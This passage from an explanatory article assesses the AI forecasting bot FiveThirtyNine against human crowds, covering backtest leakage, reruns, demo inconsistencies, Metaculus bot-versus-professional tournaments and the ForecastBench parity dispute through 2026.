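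If FiveThirtyNine was really worse than the crowd by 0.02, the difference that Halawi and colleagues treated as large, leakage would have had to remove 3.54 points of squared error over the 177 questions to make the two look equal. At the 0.134 per question that El Lahib and colleagues measured, that would take leaks on roughly 26 questions, or 15% of the test. It would probably take more, because FiveThirtyNine's questions seem to have been easier and so had less error to remove.

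Leakage on that scale is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that fixing the problems they found would lower any system's score. Repeating the original searches now would not settle the question, because websites have had two more years to update their pages. The best evidence would be the articles the bot read in 2024, if its makers kept them.

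## Results on other questions and in live tournaments

In September 2024 Danny Halawi ran FiveThirtyNine on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023, using the makers' code, including their prompts and search. The bot had a Brier score of 0.195 and the human crowd 0.141 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the bot was about midway between that and the crowd.

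Both scores are much worse than in the makers' test, probably because Halawi's questions were harder or the crowd answered them earlier. Only the gap between the bot and the crowd can be compared across the two tests. The bot was ahead by 0.0018 in the makers' test and behind by 0.054 in Halawi's.

Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.054. The assumption that gave a margin of error of about ±0.02 on the makers' 177 questions gives ±0.016 on these 324, and even twice that would be well short of the gap. If Halawi left out Platt scaling, including it would not have closed the gap either, since the average gain for later Metaculus bots was 0.016, less than a third of the difference.

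The rerun was also a backtest, and it used the same search tools that critics had faulted. Leakage usually helps a bot, so it would be more likely to hide part of the deficit than to create it. A mismatch in dates could have created a deficit, because the crowd had an unfair advantage if its forecasts were more recent than the bot's articles. Halawi had a competing system, which had come close to the crowd without matching it, and he published his result as a thread on X, not as a paper. A LessWrong reader found the numbers so bad that they wanted someone else to check the method. Nobody seems to have published a second rerun, and the makers don't seem to have published a detailed response.

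### Trying the public demo

The demo was open to anyone, and about a week after its release a computational physicist posted a long series of trials on the Effective Altruism Forum. In one trial, the physicist asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before a given year, then moved the year later a decade at a time. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, because anything that happens before 2080 also happens before 2090. The bot's forecasts stayed level from 2070 to 2080, but dropped for 2090 and rose again for 2100. Rewording the question to ask whether Iran would "have ever possessed" a weapon made little difference.

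Some of this was noise. Five runs of the 2030 question gave 30% four times and 33% once, but five runs of the 2090 question ranged from 30% to 60%. Averaging many runs might have removed the dip, but it would not have changed the bot's starting estimate of a 25% chance that Iran already had a weapon.

The physicist next asked whether anyone would break the 100-metre sprint record by 2030. The bot gave a 15% chance of someone beating Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds, which is defensible. But the probability it gave for a time below 7 seconds was about ten times the one it gave for a time below 8, although any time below 7 is also below 8. It gave a 1 in 100,000 chance of a time below 0.1 seconds, which would require running at about three times the speed of sound.

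Errors like the last one hardly affect a Brier score, since the square of 1 in 100,000 is negligible. A forecaster could therefore make them and still match the crowd on ordinary questions, but they matter more to someone who wants to know the odds of a rare disaster.

Scott Alexander found a worse problem with probabilities in the middle of the range. According to Astral Codex Ten, he asked whether Próspera, a small semi-autonomous city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 people in 2027. The bot gave a reasonable 35% but never worked out the city's current population or growth rate. It also gave 35% for a population of 100,000 in 2028. When he asked whether Joe Biden would still be president in October 2025, the bot discussed Biden's age and gave 55%, although Biden had left the race and his term would end in January 2025. Alexander suspected that the bot was instead answering the familiar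 question of whether Biden was too old to stay in office.

According to the physicist, the bot also failed to account for basic quantities when it gave nuclear power a 15% chance of becoming the largest source of American electricity by 2028. When the physicist told ChatGPT to first estimate current output, planned construction and retirements, it gave a 2% chance.

Did the news search and the long prompt help at all? The physicist compared four set-ups on two questions:

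| Set-up | China invades Taiwan by 2030 | China lands on the Moon before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine | 18% | 85% |
| Same prompt, no articles | 20% | 70% |
| Plain request for analysis and a number | 35% | 85% |
| Plain request for a number only | 30% | 80% |

The prompt may have lowered the Taiwan forecast, and the articles may have raised the Moon forecast. But two questions are too few to tell, because answers could vary by 30 points between runs. Both questions also concern distant events, for which recent news is least useful.

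### Ten questions with two weeks to run

In a small live test on 16 September 2024, the physicist recorded the bot's forecasts on ten questions that were about to close, five from Manifold and five from Metaculus, along with each site's own probability.

| Question | Bot | Manifold or Metaculus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter reaches 100 | 35% | 95% | Yes |
| Federal Reserve cuts rates by more than 0.25 points in September | 15% | 52% | Yes |
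| Congress impeaches Biden in his first term | 7% | 1.4% | No |
| Manchester City lead the Premier League on 1 October | 85% | 82% | No |
| J. D. Vance and Tim Walz shake hands at their debate | 65% | 83% | Yes |
| Dollar closes at €0.935 or more before October | 65% | 1% | No |
| US declares an mpox emergency before October | 20% | 5% | No |
| Fighting between China and the US or its regional partners kills troops before October | 30% | 1% | No |
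| California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becomes law before October | 75% | 50% | No |
| Russia bans YouTube completely before October | 60% | 2% | No |

The Federal Reserve cut rates by half a point on 18 September, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on the 29th. On 1 October Carter turned 100, Liverpool led the Premier League, and Vance and Walz shook hands.

On the rate cut, the bot's squared error was (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225, compared with (0.52 − 1)² = 0.2304 for Manifold. Over all ten questions, the squared errors added up to 3.47 for the bot and 1.19 for the two sites, giving Brier scores of 0.347 and 0.119. The bot did worse than someone who always said 50%, and the human forecast was closer to the truth on every question.

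However, a critic chose these questions and reworded some of them for the bot. The questions were also only days from resolving, and the makers had said the bot handled such questions poorly. The dollar was worth about €0.90 at the time, so a forecaster who looked up the price would have known that it was unlikely to reach €0.935 in two weeks. The result is weak evidence of how the bot would do on questions six months from resolution. It is more relevant to whether the bot could replace prediction markets, whose prices have to stay reasonable until the last day.

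### Bots against professionals

The physicist asked why the makers did not enter Metaculus's bot tournament, which offered $30,000 in prizes. FiveThirtyNine seems to have no published result in that tournament. Responding to the CAIS announcement, Metaculus wrote that Silver's scepticism was "still warranted" and that AI did not yet match experienced forecasters, though early results had been better than Metaculus expected.

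One entrant, a bot run by Metaculus, was a fairly close substitute for FiveThirtyNine. It worked in much the same way, giving GPT-4o a single prompt and news from a search service. The bot finished fourth in the first tournament, so this design was competitive with what other developers were building in 2024.

To compare bots with people, Metaculus paid ten of its Pro Forecasters to answer about 100 of the tournament's questions. It hid their forecasts from the bots, then compared the professionals' median with that of the top ten bots. For a yes-or-no question the score is:

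Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Both probabilities refer to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 71.5%, the bots score about −11. Zero means a tie. Metaculus reports these averages for the bots:

| Tournament | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
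| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The professionals won clearly in three of the first four tournaments. The bots may not have gotten worse over that year, because the intervals overlap so much that a constant true score of about −15 would fit all four results. Metaculus also added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and in the second quarter the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions but −32.9 on multiple-choice ones.

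In May 2026 Metaculus still described its comparisons as large wins for the professionals. In the spring results, which it published that September, the difference between the teams was no longer statistically significant. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

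By the next tournament, only four of them did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the bot team at −0.26, with a p-value of 0.935, meaning that equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The improvement since spring was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots scored lower, at −12.08.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

The other main live comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks, AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half come from data series such as share prices and interest rates, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model in October 2025 was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, a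 difference they called modest.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value means that the data can't rule out equal performance, but it doesn't show that performance is equal. The institute said the results fitted parity better than superiority.

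The superforecasters last made forecasts in July 2024, so they shared no questions with GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. To compare the two, Bastani and colleagues adjust each Brier score for question difficulty, relying on a chain of older models whose questions overlapped. Any error in that adjustment can grow as the chain gets longer.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this frozen baseline. Its *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch called for a contest in which both sides would answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute had listed the baseline's age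 among its caveats. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large wins on Metaculus as evidence that humans were still ahead. Since the spring and summer results, those wins no longer support that claim. The new results also avoid the problem of a frozen baseline, because professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Hatch had pointed out that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, so a tie with one group doesn't prove a tie with the other. Still, a tie with these ten professionals would be odd if AI systems were far behind elite humans.

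The possibility that models copy the market is harder to dismiss. ForecastBench shows entrants on its main leaderboard the current market forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the market's exact figure. Dominus (2026), a forum writer who analysed the leaderboard in August, found that none of its 527 forecasters clearly beat the market forecast they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on those questions may therefore mean only that both stayed near a good market forecast. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from its bots, so its result is stronger evidence of independent skill.

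### What later systems imply about the 2024 claim

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with any human who enters. One came third in spring 2026. On 20 August another was leading the summer contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He works with a company that builds such bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans. Alexander (2026) went further in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He was less sure about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Skill on other subjects also did not carry over to forecasting AI itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance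 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did so in September.

The later bots' results do not vindicate FiveThirtyNine, because those bots rely on much newer models and more elaborate research. The ten best outside bots in Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later model. The winner ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts.

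Later results make the 2024 claim harder to believe. Metaculus rates models that use a simple prompt and a news search, on a scale that puts GPT-4o at 0. Astral Codex Ten puts the professionals at about 36 on this scale, and even in May 2026 the best models were only approaching the crowd. If GPT-4o had matched the crowd with a similar set-up in 2024, the best models should have been well ahead of the crowd two years later. A better prompt could account for some of the difference, but in autumn 2025 the five best custom-built bots beat a simple bot using the same model by only 5 to 11 points.

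Hendrycks predicted that AI would soon automate most prediction markets. Bots have not replaced the markets, which have grown into a multibillion-dollar industry, but they have begun to replace some of the traders. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Some AI forecasters also depend on the markets they were supposed to replace. Good Judgment reports that one did about as well as the market when the Financial Times tested it on interest-rate decisions, and that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast, according to its own explanation.

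Silver's estimate of 15 to 20 years now looks much too long. Two years after he gave it, the best bot in Wilson's summer ranking finished ahead of six of the ten professionals.
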